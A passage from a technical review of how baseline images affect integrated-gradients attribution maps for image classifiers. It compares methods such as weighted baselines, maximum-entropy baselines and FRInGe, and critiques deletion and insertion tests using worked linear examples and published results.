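The theory behind it is that a ReLU network is linear within small regions, and that scores should reflect the region the picture is in. Yang and colleagues give the example of a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. Integrated gradients from zero gives (2.5, 3.5) for the input (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) for (4, 4). They call this misleading, since x₁ has three times the weight of x₂ at both points. But the scores are correct for a comparison with zero, because x₂ accounts for most of the function's increase below 1. Taken literally,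 the theory requires a baseline in the same linear region, which would also bring back saturation. In the earlier example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), a baseline of 1.5 gives the input 2 a score of zero.

In practice the clusters aren't that local. Yang and colleagues used nine clusters for one network and seven for another, on a dataset of 1,000 classes, so the average cluster holds more than a hundred classes' worth of images. They compared the methods on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs using two tests. The insertion test adds the highest-scored pixels and measures how far the output rises, so a higher score is better. The deletion test removes those pixels, so a lower score is better.

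| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.418 | 0.487 | 0.204 | 0.175 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.222 | 0.425 |
| Expected gradients | 0.443 | 0.526 | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Local path integration | 0.487 | 0.547 | 0.175 | 0.257 |

Local path integration beat expected gradients in every column, clearly on insertion and barely on deletion. The last column is strange because plain gradients did best and integrated gradients did worse than a random ranking, which scored 0.356. Every path method used only 20 gradients per map, which is very few for expected gradients. Expected gradients improved with more, while local path integration did better with five baselines than expected gradients did with 20. Part of local path integration's advantage may therefore come from needing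 fewer samples.

### Giving baselines unequal weights

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, object to treating all baselines as equally informative. They compute a separate map for each baseline and count how many of the map's highest-scored pixels they must mask to halve the network's output. They weight each baseline in inverse proportion to that count, so a baseline whose map needs 1,000 pixels masked gets four times the weight of one whose map needs 4,000.

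They used six baselines: black, white, the picture's median colour, the average colour of its corners, and two noise images. They call the equal-weight average of these six "expected gradients", but none of the six is a training image, so the comparison is weak evidence about the method Erion and colleagues proposed. Across seven networks, the weights improved the average deletion score from 0.0575 to 0.0428. Using the weights took 3.45 seconds per image instead of 0.60.

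The deletion result is partly circular, because the weights favour baselines whose maps do well under pixel removal, which is also what the test measures. The overlap between the map and a human outline of the object rose from 0.407 to 0.455. This is more independent evidence, although it assumes that the network uses the object.

Weighting the baselines also makes two maps from the same network harder to compare. The scores in each map add up to the output for the picture minus the weighted average output of the baselines, and that average changes from picture to picture because the weights do.

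### Baselines with a neutral prediction

*Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) weights the baseline images so that the map explains why the network gave this output rather than a neutral one. For a classifier, the neutral output is the average of its class probabilities over the data. With ten equally common digits, that is about 10% for each. Many images could produce this output, so Hentschel averages over the real images whose outputs are close to it.

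Each training image is weighted by a bell curve centered on the neutral logits, so images with logits further from neutral count less. A small correction then makes the weighted average of the logits exactly neutral. The scores therefore always add up to the picture's logit minus the neutral logit, whereas in ordinary expected gradients they add up to the picture's logit minus the reference set's average logit.

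Hentschel tested this on 8-by-8-pixel images of digits, with a network that classified 98.1% of the test images correctly. The weights were equivalent to averaging equally over about 341 of the 1,257 training images. Averaged over all 540 test images, the importance of each pixel was nearly the same as with expected gradients (a correlation of 0.989), while the correlation with a black baseline was 0.754. Individual maps differed more, and the two averaging methods agreed on the most important pixel in only about 55% of images.

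These results show that the weights matter for single pictures, but they don't show which map is better, since Hentschel takes the neutral question as the standard. The method also looks hard to apply to ImageNet, because a photograph to which a good classifier gives all 1,000 classes similar probabilities would be very odd. Hentschel notes that the weighting becomes less selective as the number of outputs grows. By the paper's formula, with 999 independent outputs, going from one training image to 1.28 million would narrow the bell curve by only about 1.4%.

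A companion paper, *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (2026), makes the same criticism of how Shapley values are used, since users often pick the reference set because it is convenient or looks representative.

### Small or lopsided reference sets

A set of baselines chosen for convenience is usually small. For a linear model, only the mean of the baselines matters, so any error in the mean image causes a proportional error in the attribution map. ImageNet's colour channels have a standard deviation of about 0.225 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the average of 20 random photographs differs from the true average by about 0.05 at a typical pixel. With 200 photographs, the difference is about 0.016.

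Averaging over too few noise baselines leaves speckle in the map, because the errors at neighbouring pixels are unrelated. Too few photographs leave soft patches and faint outlines of objects from the baselines, because neighbouring errors are correlated. Most people recognise speckle as noise, but they could easily mistake a patch for something the network had detected.

A large set of baseline images can still mislead if one class dominates it. Suppose a network gives a score of 0.9 to scans of diseased patients and 0.1 to scans of healthy patients, and we explain a scan that scored 0.9.

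| Reference set | Average output | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| All healthy | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Half healthy, half diseased | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 90% diseased | 0.82 | 0.08 |

In the last row, most of the baselines also show signs of disease, so those signs get little credit. The map mainly shows how this scan differs from other diseased scans. Software that rescales each map to full brightness hides the difference in total, because a map with a total of 0.08 can look as vivid as one with a total of 0.8.

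The baseline images can all come from one class by accident. ImageNet's training images come in one folder per class, and the first contains pictures of tench, a kind of fish. A program that loads the first 200 files without shuffling will explain every photograph by comparison with tench. Choosing a single opposing class on purpose, however, can be useful.

### Finding a shortcut

A good reference set can reveal that a network relies on something it shouldn't. The altered digits in the *Distill* article had a corner patch with an intensity of 255 × y/9 for the digit y, so it was black for a 0 and white for a 9. The map that highlighted this patch came from expected gradients with training images as baselines.

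Training images suit this problem because their patches have ten different brightnesses, so any patch differs from the patch in about nine baselines out of ten. A black baseline would give no credit to the patch on a 0, which is black, and a white baseline would give none to the patch on a 9, which is white.

The same article describes a shortcut that expected gradients doesn't reveal. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee scattered noise over each digit, with an intensity that encoded the label. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate, but its expected gradients maps looked just like those of an untrained network. A map can highlight a clue in one corner, but it has no good way to show one spread over the whole image.

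Both datasets are artificial. In real images, the reference set can hide a shortcut that always appears in the same place. Suppose a hospital prints the same marker in the corner of all its scans, and a network trained on scans from several hospitals has learned to associate that marker with disease. If the scan being explained and all the baselines come from that hospital, the marker's pixels are identical in all of them and score zero. Adding scans from the other hospitals to the baselines would let the marker show up in the map.

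## Can the network itself say what a blank image is?

People choose black, blurred and noisy baselines because those images look empty to them, and reference sets because the images look typical. Neither choice depends on how the network responds. An image that looks blank to a person can push a classifier towards a particular class, so several researchers have proposed using the network's output to decide which image counts as neutral.

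### Blank patches and crossword puzzles

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested how classifiers respond when part of a photograph is blank. They compared two ImageNet networks of similar size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and so needs a value at every pixel. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and processes them as a set of tokens. The team removed more and more patches from each of 10,000 validation photographs, painting them black for ResNet-50 and leaving out their tokens for ViT-S, which works because a transformer accepts a set of any size.

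When half of the patches were black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. ViT-S's predictions stayed spread almost evenly over the classes. In one example, both networks correctly classified the full picture as a flatworm. For three masked versions, ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", while ViT-S predicted "flatworm" twice and "sea slug" once. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias because it comes from whatever replaces the missing pixels, not from their loss.

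ResNet-50 changed its answers quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least prominent patches first. With a quarter of the picture masked, its new answers were mostly unrelated to the original ones. Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave results close to those for black. Blur reduced the bias without eliminating it, but it also removes less information, since the researchers could still roughly identify the objects in fully blurred pictures.

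The bias depends on the training images. After retraining on photographs with half of the patches blacked out at random, ResNet-50 kept its original answers much better, whereas ViT-S hardly changed. A network apparently associates black squares with crosswords only if its training images contained black squares mainly in crosswords and similar pictures.

The same problem affects explanations. LIME replaces random regions of a picture with a fill colour and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for every pair of colours. For ResNet-50, these regions agreed barely more than randomly chosen ones would.

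Blacking out patches can still bias a transformer's predictions. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned a larger vision transformer, ViT-B16, to detect tumours in brain scans. When they blacked out parts of the scan that didn't matter, its prediction could change from "tumor" to "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. The shift towards "healthy" persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely.

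They measure the bias by comparing how often the network gives each classification on masked and unmasked scans, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If a network classifies half of the original scans and 90% of the masked ones as healthy, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The divergence compares only totals, so it would not detect a bias if masking changed as many classifications from "tumor" to "healthy" as from "healthy" to "tumor".

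Much of this applies only loosely to integrated gradients. A black baseline is black everywhere, so blending it with the picture gives evenly dimmed photographs, without the sharp-edged squares that resemble a crossword. Leaving out tokens won't work as a remedy, because a token is either present or absent and integrated gradients needs a continuous path between the two. Jain and colleagues had the same problem with Fong and Vedaldi's optimised masks, which also need values between present and absent.

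Tan tested blank images more directly by feeding plain images of every brightness into networks trained on MNIST digits and recording the entropy of the output. Entropy, −Σ p log p summed over the class probabilities p, is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same share, which for ten digits gives ln 10, or about 2.3. For some networks the entropy peaked close to an input of zero, which in this encoding is a dark grey 13% of the way from black to white. For a more elaborate convolutional network trained on the same digits, the peak was well away from zero. So the plain image that gives the highest entropy can differ between networks trained on the same task.

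### Neutral according to the output

Tan distinguishes between baselines that are uninformative to people, relative to the data, and to the model. Black images and noise are chosen because they look uninformative to people, but he points out that black would be a poor baseline for a classifier that tells black images from white ones. Averages over training images are uninformative relative to the data. He argues that hardly anyone had proposed a baseline that is uninformative to the model, although the model is what we want to explain.

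Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, reach a similar position by considering how people use predictions. They define a neutrality value as the output at which a decision changes. If a bank refuses credit when the predicted risk of default is above 0.5, then 0.5 is neutral, because a prediction of exactly 0.5 gives the bank no reason to approve or refuse credit. On this view, "missing" means that the model gives the user no basis for a choice, so the baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where the output equals the neutrality value.

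If the baseline is an image on which the network is undecided, there is no need to guess which images the network treats as blank, because its output can be checked. The total of the scores also has a clear meaning, since by completeness it equals how far the output is from the point of indecision.

The two-pixel model f = x₁ × x₂ shows how much this leaves undecided. The image is again (1, 0.5), which gives an output of 0.5. Suppose an output of 0.25 is neutral.

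| Neutral baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of the white pixel | Score of the grey pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0.25, 1) | 0.25 | 0.5625 | −0.3125 |

All three baselines are exactly neutral and each pair of scores adds up to 0.25, yet only the white pixel gets a nonzero score in the first map, only the grey pixel does in the second, and the grey pixel gets a large negative score in the third. Every point on the curve ab = 0.25 between the last two baselines is also neutral, so we can give the white pixel any score from 0 to 0.5625 by choosing a different neutral baseline.

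A photograph has far more degrees of freedom, one for each of its 150,528 input numbers. Requiring one output to equal 0.5 typically removes one of them, and requiring all 1,000 ImageNet classes to be equally likely removes 999, which leaves about 149,500. A neutral output therefore doesn't determine the attribution map, and each method has to add its own criterion to pick one image.

### Equal percentiles

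Izzo and colleagues add a condition they call fairness. They set every feature that raises the output to the same percentile p of its values in the data, and every feature that lowers the output to percentile 1 − p. As p goes from 0 to 1, the output climbs from its lowest possible value to its highest, so if it changes continuously it must equal the neutrality value at some p. The feature values at that p are the baseline.

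In the two-pixel model the output rises with both pixels. If both are uniformly distributed between black and white, equal percentiles mean equal brightness, and the fair neutral baseline is (0.5, 0.5). The grey pixel matches it and scores zero. The blind spot for a single colour has returned, this time with the network's approval of the colour. (Izzo and colleagues compute Shapley values instead of integrated gradients, but the two agree for this model.)

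The argument works for a single layer. For deeper networks, the method treats each unit as a small network and works backwards from the output, which gives one baseline for each unit in the first hidden layer. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the method is impractical for the networks that classify photographs.

They tested it on 100 synthetic datasets with five independent features each, and on records of credit card clients with 23 features. In one test, they replaced the features with their baseline values, most important first, and tracked how far the output was from neutral. Only the neutral baseline brought this distance steadily down to zero. Replacing every feature with a neutral baseline always gives a neutral output, so only the steadiness of the decline is informative. In a second test, they replaced the top-ranked features with averages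 and retrained the network to see how much accuracy it lost. Averaging over the data did best on the synthetic datasets, and the neutral baseline did best on the credit card records.

*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) uses optimisation to learn a baseline value for each input from the network. Its most useful test uses a decision tree for MNIST digits, whose true Shapley values can be worked out from its structure. The learned values gave more accurate scores than the alternatives in this test. Tests with a known right answer are rare in this field, although a tree built for the purpose is much simpler to explain than an image classifier.

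### The nearest point on the boundary

Morasso and colleagues propose a separate baseline for each input. They call a baseline optimal if it lies on the decision boundary, lies within the region the data occupy, and is the closest such point to the input. Their algorithm, Informed Baseline Search, finds candidates for a network with two classes:

1. Start from an input and compute the probability of class 1.
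2. Pick a random training example from the class that is currently losing.
3. Move towards it by a fraction of the distance equal to the gap between the probability and 0.5, multiplied by a factor that can shrink with each step.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the probability is 0.5, to within a chosen precision.

Running the search many times produces a collection of boundary points, from which the user picks the one closest to the input.

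We can follow the search in the two-pixel model by using 0.25 as the neutral output and a single black image for the losing class. The output at (1, 0.5) is 0.25 too high, so the first step goes a quarter of the way to black and reaches (0.75, 0.375), where the output is 0.281. The second step covers 3% of the remaining distance. The search converges to (0.707, 0.354), and this baseline gives each pixel 0.125. But the neutral point closest to the picture is about (0.93, 0.27), which gives the white pixel 0.026 and the grey pixel 0.224. The grey pixel gets most of the credit because darkening it is the shortest way to lower the output.

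Morasso and colleagues want the closest boundary point for two reasons. First, a straight line from a distant baseline may cross the boundary several times, and they think the gradients collected at the extra crossings corrupt the map. The line from the closest point doesn't cross the boundary again, because any other crossing would be closer to the input. Second, they want every score to be positive. At the closest point, the line to the input is perpendicular to the boundary and points in the same direction as the gradient, so each pixel's change has the same sign as its gradient there. The scores are then positive as long as no pixel's average gradient along the line has the opposite sign to its change.

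That second property has a cost, which is easiest to see in a linear model with weights wᵢ. The closest neutral point then lies along the direction of the weights, and the score of pixel i works out as

(F(x) − c) × wᵢ² / Σwⱼ²

where c is the neutral output. The pixel's own value has disappeared. Every picture gets the same map, scaled up or down, so the blind spot for black is gone, but so is any information about what is in this particular picture. (The formula ignores the limits on pixel values and the requirement to stay near the data.) Real networks aren't linear, but the example shows that a positive map isn't necessarily a more faithful one. If every score is positive, the sign also can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, and Morasso and colleagues advise looking at the pixel's change and its average gradient separately.

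For photographs, the closest boundary point is usually the original picture with a tiny, invisible alteration, the kind of baseline that the 2017 paper warned against. The search avoids such points by mixing the current image with a training example at each step, so every candidate is a blend of real images. But a blend of many brain scans may not resemble any scan the network has seen.

All the tests used synthetic data. Two datasets had two features, one had three, and the last had 2,500 simulated brain images of 5,290 pixels each, of which 53 were informative. In two dimensions, the boundary points matched those from SplineCAM, which computes a network's boundary exactly. For the images, Morasso and colleagues could only check that the points fell between the two classes in a two-dimensional projection. The baselines from the search gave only positive scores, while a random baseline gave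 both positive and negative scores. These results confirm that the method does what it was designed to do, but they don't establish that the resulting maps are more accurate, because Morasso and colleagues didn't score the maps against the 53 informative pixels.

### The image of maximum entropy

With more than two classes, neutrality needs a broader definition than a probability of one half. Tan chooses the image that gives the network's output the highest entropy, so the class probabilities are as equal as possible. He finds it by gradient ascent, adjusting an image step by step to raise the entropy. One version forces every pixel to have the same value, and another lets each pixel vary. The search needs to run only once for each network, because the same baseline is used for every picture.

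In small artificial tables where he knew which features mattered, the baseline value that gave the most accurate scores was close to the one with the highest entropy. The important features aren't known for real images, so he used a deletion test. It replaces the highest-scored pixels with the corresponding values of the maximum-entropy image and measures how much the network's uncertainty increases. A larger increase indicates better scores.

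| Baseline | Digits, fully connected network | Digits, convolutional network | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map, for comparison | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |
| Black | 0.250 | 0.504 | 0.381 |
| Zero | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| Uniform noise | 0.210 | 0.471 | 0.447 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| Maximum entropy, one value | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| Maximum entropy, free pixels | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |

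A maximum-entropy baseline came first on both digit networks, though on the convolutional one it beat the zero baseline by only 0.011. On CIFAR-10, the only set of photographs tested, Gaussian noise did slightly better. That is a fairly weak result for the method, because the test favours it. The same image serves as both the baseline and the fill, and the test measures the quantity that this image maximises.

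### Moving the picture towards a uniform prediction

*FRInGe* drops the fixed baseline image altogether. It takes a uniform prediction as its reference, which for ImageNet means a probability of 0.001 for each of 1,000 classes, and changes the picture gradually until the network's prediction approaches that. Whatever image the process ends on plays the part of the baseline. The steps are as follows:

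1. Compute the network's class probabilities for the picture.
2. Plan a route from these probabilities to the uniform ones. The square roots of any set of probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere, so the route is the shortest arc between two points, divided into equal stages.
3. Find a small change to the pixels that moves the prediction towards the next stage. The calculation balances progress against the size and roughness of the change.
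4. Limit the step, so that neither the prediction nor the picture changes too much at once, and apply it.
5. Repeat for every stage, adding up each pixel's change times the gradient of the class's logit, and reverse the sign at the end so that the scores run from the final image back to the picture.

If the network puts nearly all its probability on "goldfinch", the halfway stage gives goldfinch about 52% and divides the rest equally among the other 999 classes. With the settings for ResNet-18, a picture that the network classifies confidently needs about 125 stages.

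Martino and Tschiatschek, who developed the method, compared it with ten others on 1,001 ImageNet validation photographs, using six networks. Its clearest gain was on the insertion version of Magnitude Aligned Scoring. This test starts from a blurred picture and gradually restores the original, lowering the result when the share of the total attribution restored so far differs from the share of the network's confidence recovered. A higher result is better.

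| Network | Integrated gradients | *FRInGe* without smoothing | *FRInGe* | Blur path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.443 | 0.399 | 0.597 | 0.577 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.516 | 0.477 | 0.648 | 0.619 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.577 | 0.554 | 0.679 | 0.662 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.588 | 0.581 | 0.691 | 0.666 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.673 | 0.681 | 0.761 | 0.735 |
| VGG-19 | 0.479 | 0.413 | 0.588 | 0.596 |

The full method outperformed all ten other methods on five of the six networks. On ordinary insertion and deletion tests, the blur path of Xu and colleagues did better. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that this may be partly because those tests also use blur to fill in missing pixels, and they note that their own smoothing favours coarse detail in a similar way.

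The column without smoothing matters most for the idea of a neutral reference. This version keeps the uniform target and the planned route but drops the two terms that make changes to the image smooth. It did worse than ordinary integrated gradients on five of the six networks. The full method's gain therefore depends on the preference for smooth changes, which is an assumption about images that doesn't come from the network. The uniform target may still contribute, but the ablations don't include a version with smoothing and no target.

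The process also often fails to reach a uniform prediction. Even without the limit on pixel changes, the average KL divergence between the final prediction and a uniform one was 0.148 for ResNet-18 and 2.435 for ResNet-50. A prediction spread evenly over fewer than 90 of the 1,000 classes would have the same divergence as the ResNet-50 average. Adding the limit made the path integral more accurate but tended to leave the final prediction further from uniform.

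Even a baseline with an exactly uniform prediction wouldn't determine the total of the scores. The softmax gives equal probabilities whenever the logits are equal, whether they are all 2 or all −3. If the picture's logit is 12, the scores add up to 10 when the baseline's logits are all 2 and to 15 when they are all −3, though both baselines are equally neutral.

The method is also slow. On ResNet-18 it took 55 seconds per picture, compared with 2.9 seconds for integrated gradients with 300 steps, and on ResNet-152 it took more than five minutes. A faster variant, FRInGe-B, tracks only the probability of the class being explained and lowers it to 1 in 1,000. Its final image may not be neutral, because the network could be nearly certain of another class.

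### No preference and no information

All these methods look for an input where the network's output favors no class, and they treat that input as carrying no information. But such an input can still carry information, and the output can favor a class even when the input carries none.

A cat-or-dog classifier may give each class 50% for a photograph of a cat beside a dog, because strong evidence for one balances strong evidence for the other. Similarly, if we read the two-pixel model's output as the probability of one of two classes, the picture (1, 0.5) gets a probability of 0.5, which is already maximum entropy. *FRInGe* would therefore take no steps and return an empty map, although blacking out either pixel would take the output from 0.5 to 0.

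An image can also become neutral to the network while looking almost the same. In one example on ResNet-18, Martino and Tschiatschek removed both the smoothing and the geometric correction from their method. The entropy of the prediction rose substantially, but the images along the path stayed visually close to the original. A person would still see the object in them, and the explanation would depend on speckled changes that are hard to see. Smoothing makes such endpoints less likely, but it relies on a human idea of what removing information should look like, and a baseline defined by the network was supposed to avoid that.

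The gap is widest when some classes are rarer than others. Suppose a disease affects 1% of the people who are scanned. A well-calibrated network that learned nothing from a scan should give a probability of 1%, not 50%. A scan that raises the probability to 50% has multiplied the odds of disease by 99. If we use that scan as the baseline for a patient whose predicted probability is 40%, the scores add up to −0.1. The map as a whole then counts as evidence against the disease, even though the patient's own scan raised their estimated risk forty-fold.

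Sridhar and colleagues' remedy for missingness bias incidentally leads to the 1% answer. They leave the network unchanged and pass its logits through a small linear correction, fitted so that the corrected prediction for a masked scan matches the original prediction for the unmasked one. If every patch were black, the logits would be the same for every scan, so the best correction would output how often the network predicts each class on unmasked scans. Hentschel's neutral output, the average of the class probabilities over the data, follows the same idea of what a network should output when its input contains no information.

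On ImageNet the distinction matters less, because the average prediction is already close to uniform. For a two-class medical network it can reverse the sign of the total attribution. Izzo and colleagues' definition handles this case better than a fixed 50% does, because it lets the decision-maker set the neutrality value. A clinic that orders a biopsy whenever the risk is above 5% would use 5%, and its maps would explain why a patient's predicted risk is above or below that threshold. The clinic would choose the threshold by weighing the consequences of a biopsy against those of a missed tumour, without using the network.

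## Can deletion tests show which baseline is best?

Looking at maps can't settle which baseline is best. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* includes digit images with a corner patch that gives away the label. Most viewers would probably prefer the edge detector's neat outline of the digit to the correct map. But Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee removed the patch from the test images and confirmed that the network had used it.

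Removing the patch was a small deletion test. To compare baselines with a full deletion test, we compute a map from each baseline, replace the image pixels that the map scores highest with a fill value, and prefer the baseline whose map makes the output fall fastest. But the network still needs a value for every deleted pixel, so the test requires its own definition of missingness, which is the problem the baseline was supposed to solve.

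### Two published comparisons

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee ran deletion tests on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. They deleted a growing share of the highest-scoring pixels, filling them with either an average value or a blurred copy of the photograph, and plotted the logit for the correct class as a fraction of its original value. A random ranking served as the control. Averaging over training images and averaging over uniform noise beat most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well, but only when the fill was also blurred. Both blurs had a width of 20 pixels.

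They also worried that most of a deleted pixel's content could be inferred from its neighbours, so in another test they replaced a whole box around each map's centre of mass. All the baselines performed about the same, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee suspect that this is because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph. If we use absolute values, the centre of mass of a square noise map typically falls within about a third of a pixel of the centre in each direction, whatever the size of the image. The random map is therefore a much tougher control than it sounds, because its box was always central, which is a good guess for ImageNet.

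Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, ran deletion tests on five tabular datasets, including spam emails, credit card transactions and motion-sensor readings. They tested integrated gradients and three other attribution methods that need a baseline, replacing the deleted features with random noise and measuring the drop in F1 score. They used a small network with one hidden layer because deeper networks tend to compensate for noise.

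No baseline was best in every test. On average, a constant, a blurred copy of the input, Gaussian noise around the input and a sample of training data all did well. The uniform and maximum-distance baselines often did little or no better than a random ranking, although uniform noise had been among the best choices for photographs. On the credit card data, all the baselines did equally well.

Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform noise and maximum distance produce values unlike any real record, which is plausible for skewed features. If most transactions are for less than £100 and the largest is for £20,000, a uniform draw will usually be in the thousands. The constant baseline did well because they had standardised the continuous features to have a mean of zero, so a baseline of zeros was the average record. A zero baseline has this advantage for photographs only if they are normalised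 in the same way.

### The fill decides the winner

For a linear model, we can work out exactly which baseline a deletion test will prefer. Let

F(x) = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

and let b be the image that supplies the fill values. Replacing xᵢ with bᵢ lowers the output by

wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ)

This is the integrated gradients score of pixel i with baseline b. The effects of several deletions add up, so after we delete a set of pixels the output is F(x) minus the sum of their scores. For any k, deleting the k pixels with the highest scores gives the lowest output. Ranking the pixels by integrated gradients with baseline b therefore gives the lowest possible curve at every point. Another baseline can match this curve by producing the same order, but it can't give a lower one.

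Here is an example with three pixels:

F(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 8x₃

The image (1, 0, 0.5) has a white, a black and a mid-grey pixel, and the model's output for it is 7. With a black baseline the scores are 3, 0 and 4, so the grey pixel ranks first. With a mid-grey baseline they are 1.5, 1 and 0, so the white pixel ranks first. With a white baseline they are 0, 2 and −4, so the black pixel ranks first. The table gives the average output after one, two and three deletions, and a lower output is better.

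| Baseline of the map | Black fill | Mid-grey fill | White fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.00 | 5.67 | 10.33 |
| Mid-grey | 2.67 | 4.83 | 7.00 |
| White | 3.67 | 5.00 | 6.33 |

A deletion test favours the baseline that matches the fill used for the deleted pixels. Someone could make either black or white look best by deleting with that colour, without changing the network, the image or the attribution method.

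Averaging the deletion test over many fills still favours one baseline, and which one depends on the fills used. In a linear model with a fixed deletion order, averaging the results over fills is the same as deleting with the average fill. In the table, the averages for the three baselines are 5.67, 4.83 and 5.00, which match the mid-grey column. Likewise, if we replace deleted pixels with those of random training photographs, the expected drop for pixel i is wᵢ(xᵢ − meanᵢ), which is the expected gradients score with the training set as its reference distribution.

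The proof assumes that we rank pixels by signed score. If we rank by absolute value, which is how most published maps are drawn, we would delete the grey pixel first when using the white-baseline map's scores, because its score of −4 has the largest magnitude. Replacing it with white raises the output from 7 to 11.

Real networks aren't linear, so the baseline that matches the fill isn't guaranteed to score best. In the earlier two-pixel model f = x₁ × x₂, blacking out either pixel of the image (1, 0.5) takes the output to zero, so every ranking of the pixels gets the same score. But the tendency is easy to see in results from real networks. The blurred baseline caught up with the leaders in the *Distill* tests when the fill was blurred, and Tan's maximum-entropy image won on digits in a test that used it as the fill.

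### Eleven ways to delete a pixel

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, applied more than 15 attribution methods to ResNet50 on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and ranked the methods with 11 different fills: zero, the dataset's mean colour, its median colour, the photograph's own mean colour, one random colour, uniform noise, Gaussian noise, pixels shuffled across the whole image, pixels shuffled locally, and two that scramble the image's spatial frequencies. The ranking from the deletion test changed so much from one fill to another that they consider it unreliable for comparing methods. The ranking was just as unstable with nine fills on a vision transformer.

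The paper also has two propositions about the linear model. In the first, deleted pixels are filled with zero. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline, gradient times input, and occlusion, which covers one pixel at a time, all give pixel i the score wᵢxᵢ. RISE, which averages the output over many random masks, ranks the pixels in the same order. All four methods are therefore optimal. This is the result derived above with b = 0, and it holds for integrated gradients only because its baseline is the same as the fill.

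The other proposition covers a fill that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each deleted pixel. Picard and colleagues conclude that plain gradients and SmoothGrad are the best methods for this fill, because both rank the pixels by their weights wᵢ. The sign appears to be wrong. The noise averages one half, so adding it raises the output by wᵢ/2 on average instead of lowering it. For f = 2x₁ + x₂, adding noise to the first pixel raises the output by 1 on average, and adding it to the second raises it by 0.5. The lowest curve therefore comes from disturbing the pixel with the smallest weight first, the reverse of what the proposition claims. The proposition would be correct if the noise were subtracted. Their broader conclusion, that the fill determines the best method even for a linear model, doesn't depend on the sign.

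### Subtracting one test from the other

The insertion test instead starts with an image made entirely of fill and restores the highest-scored pixels first. Yang and colleagues proposed DiffID, a metric that subtracts the network's output in the deletion test from its output in the insertion test. Both tests give the network altered images, and Yang and colleagues hoped the subtraction would largely cancel the effect of the alteration.

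A linear model shows what the subtraction leaves behind. Let Sₖ be the sum of wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) over the k highest-ranked pixels. After k steps, the insertion output is F(b) + Sₖ and the deletion output is F(x) − Sₖ. The difference is

2Sₖ − (F(x) − F(b))

The second part is the same for every map, so the best map is again the one that maximizes Sₖ, which is integrated gradients with baseline b. Subtracting removes some of what the altered images have in common, but using the fill as the baseline still gives the best score.

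If the insertion and deletion tests use different fills, the difference between their scores favours the average of the two fills as the baseline. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) explains that in the original tests, from the paper that introduced RISE, insertion starts from a blurred photograph and deletion ends with a black image. The difference between those scores would favour a blurred photograph at half brightness. Yang and colleagues replaced black with the picture's mean, because black patches can create sharp edges that influence the network.

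*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (May 2026) compares three baselines by DiffID, where higher is better, on 500 ImageNet photographs with the network ResNet18. It tests ordinary integrated gradients and two methods that also accumulate gradients from the baseline to the picture, but not along a straight line. Guided integrated gradients changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first, and spectral integrated gradients brings in the picture's broad structure before its fine detail.

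| Method | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Switching the baseline from zero to blur nearly doubled the score of ordinary integrated gradients. This doesn't establish that blur is the best baseline, because the paper doesn't state which fill its insertion and deletion tests used. If the tests followed the original recipe, they favored blur from the start. If they followed Yang and colleagues, they favored the mean, which would make blur's win over it more impressive.

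The other two rows are a reason for caution, whichever fill was used. Guided integrated gradients did best with the mean and spectral integrated gradients did best with zero, so each of the three methods has a different best baseline. The baseline also changes how good a new method looks. Spectral integrated gradients beat ordinary integrated gradients by 0.189 when both started from zero, but by only 0.010 when both started from a blurred image. The paper's main comparison uses the zero baseline for ordinary integrated gradients, which is the weakest of the three for that method.

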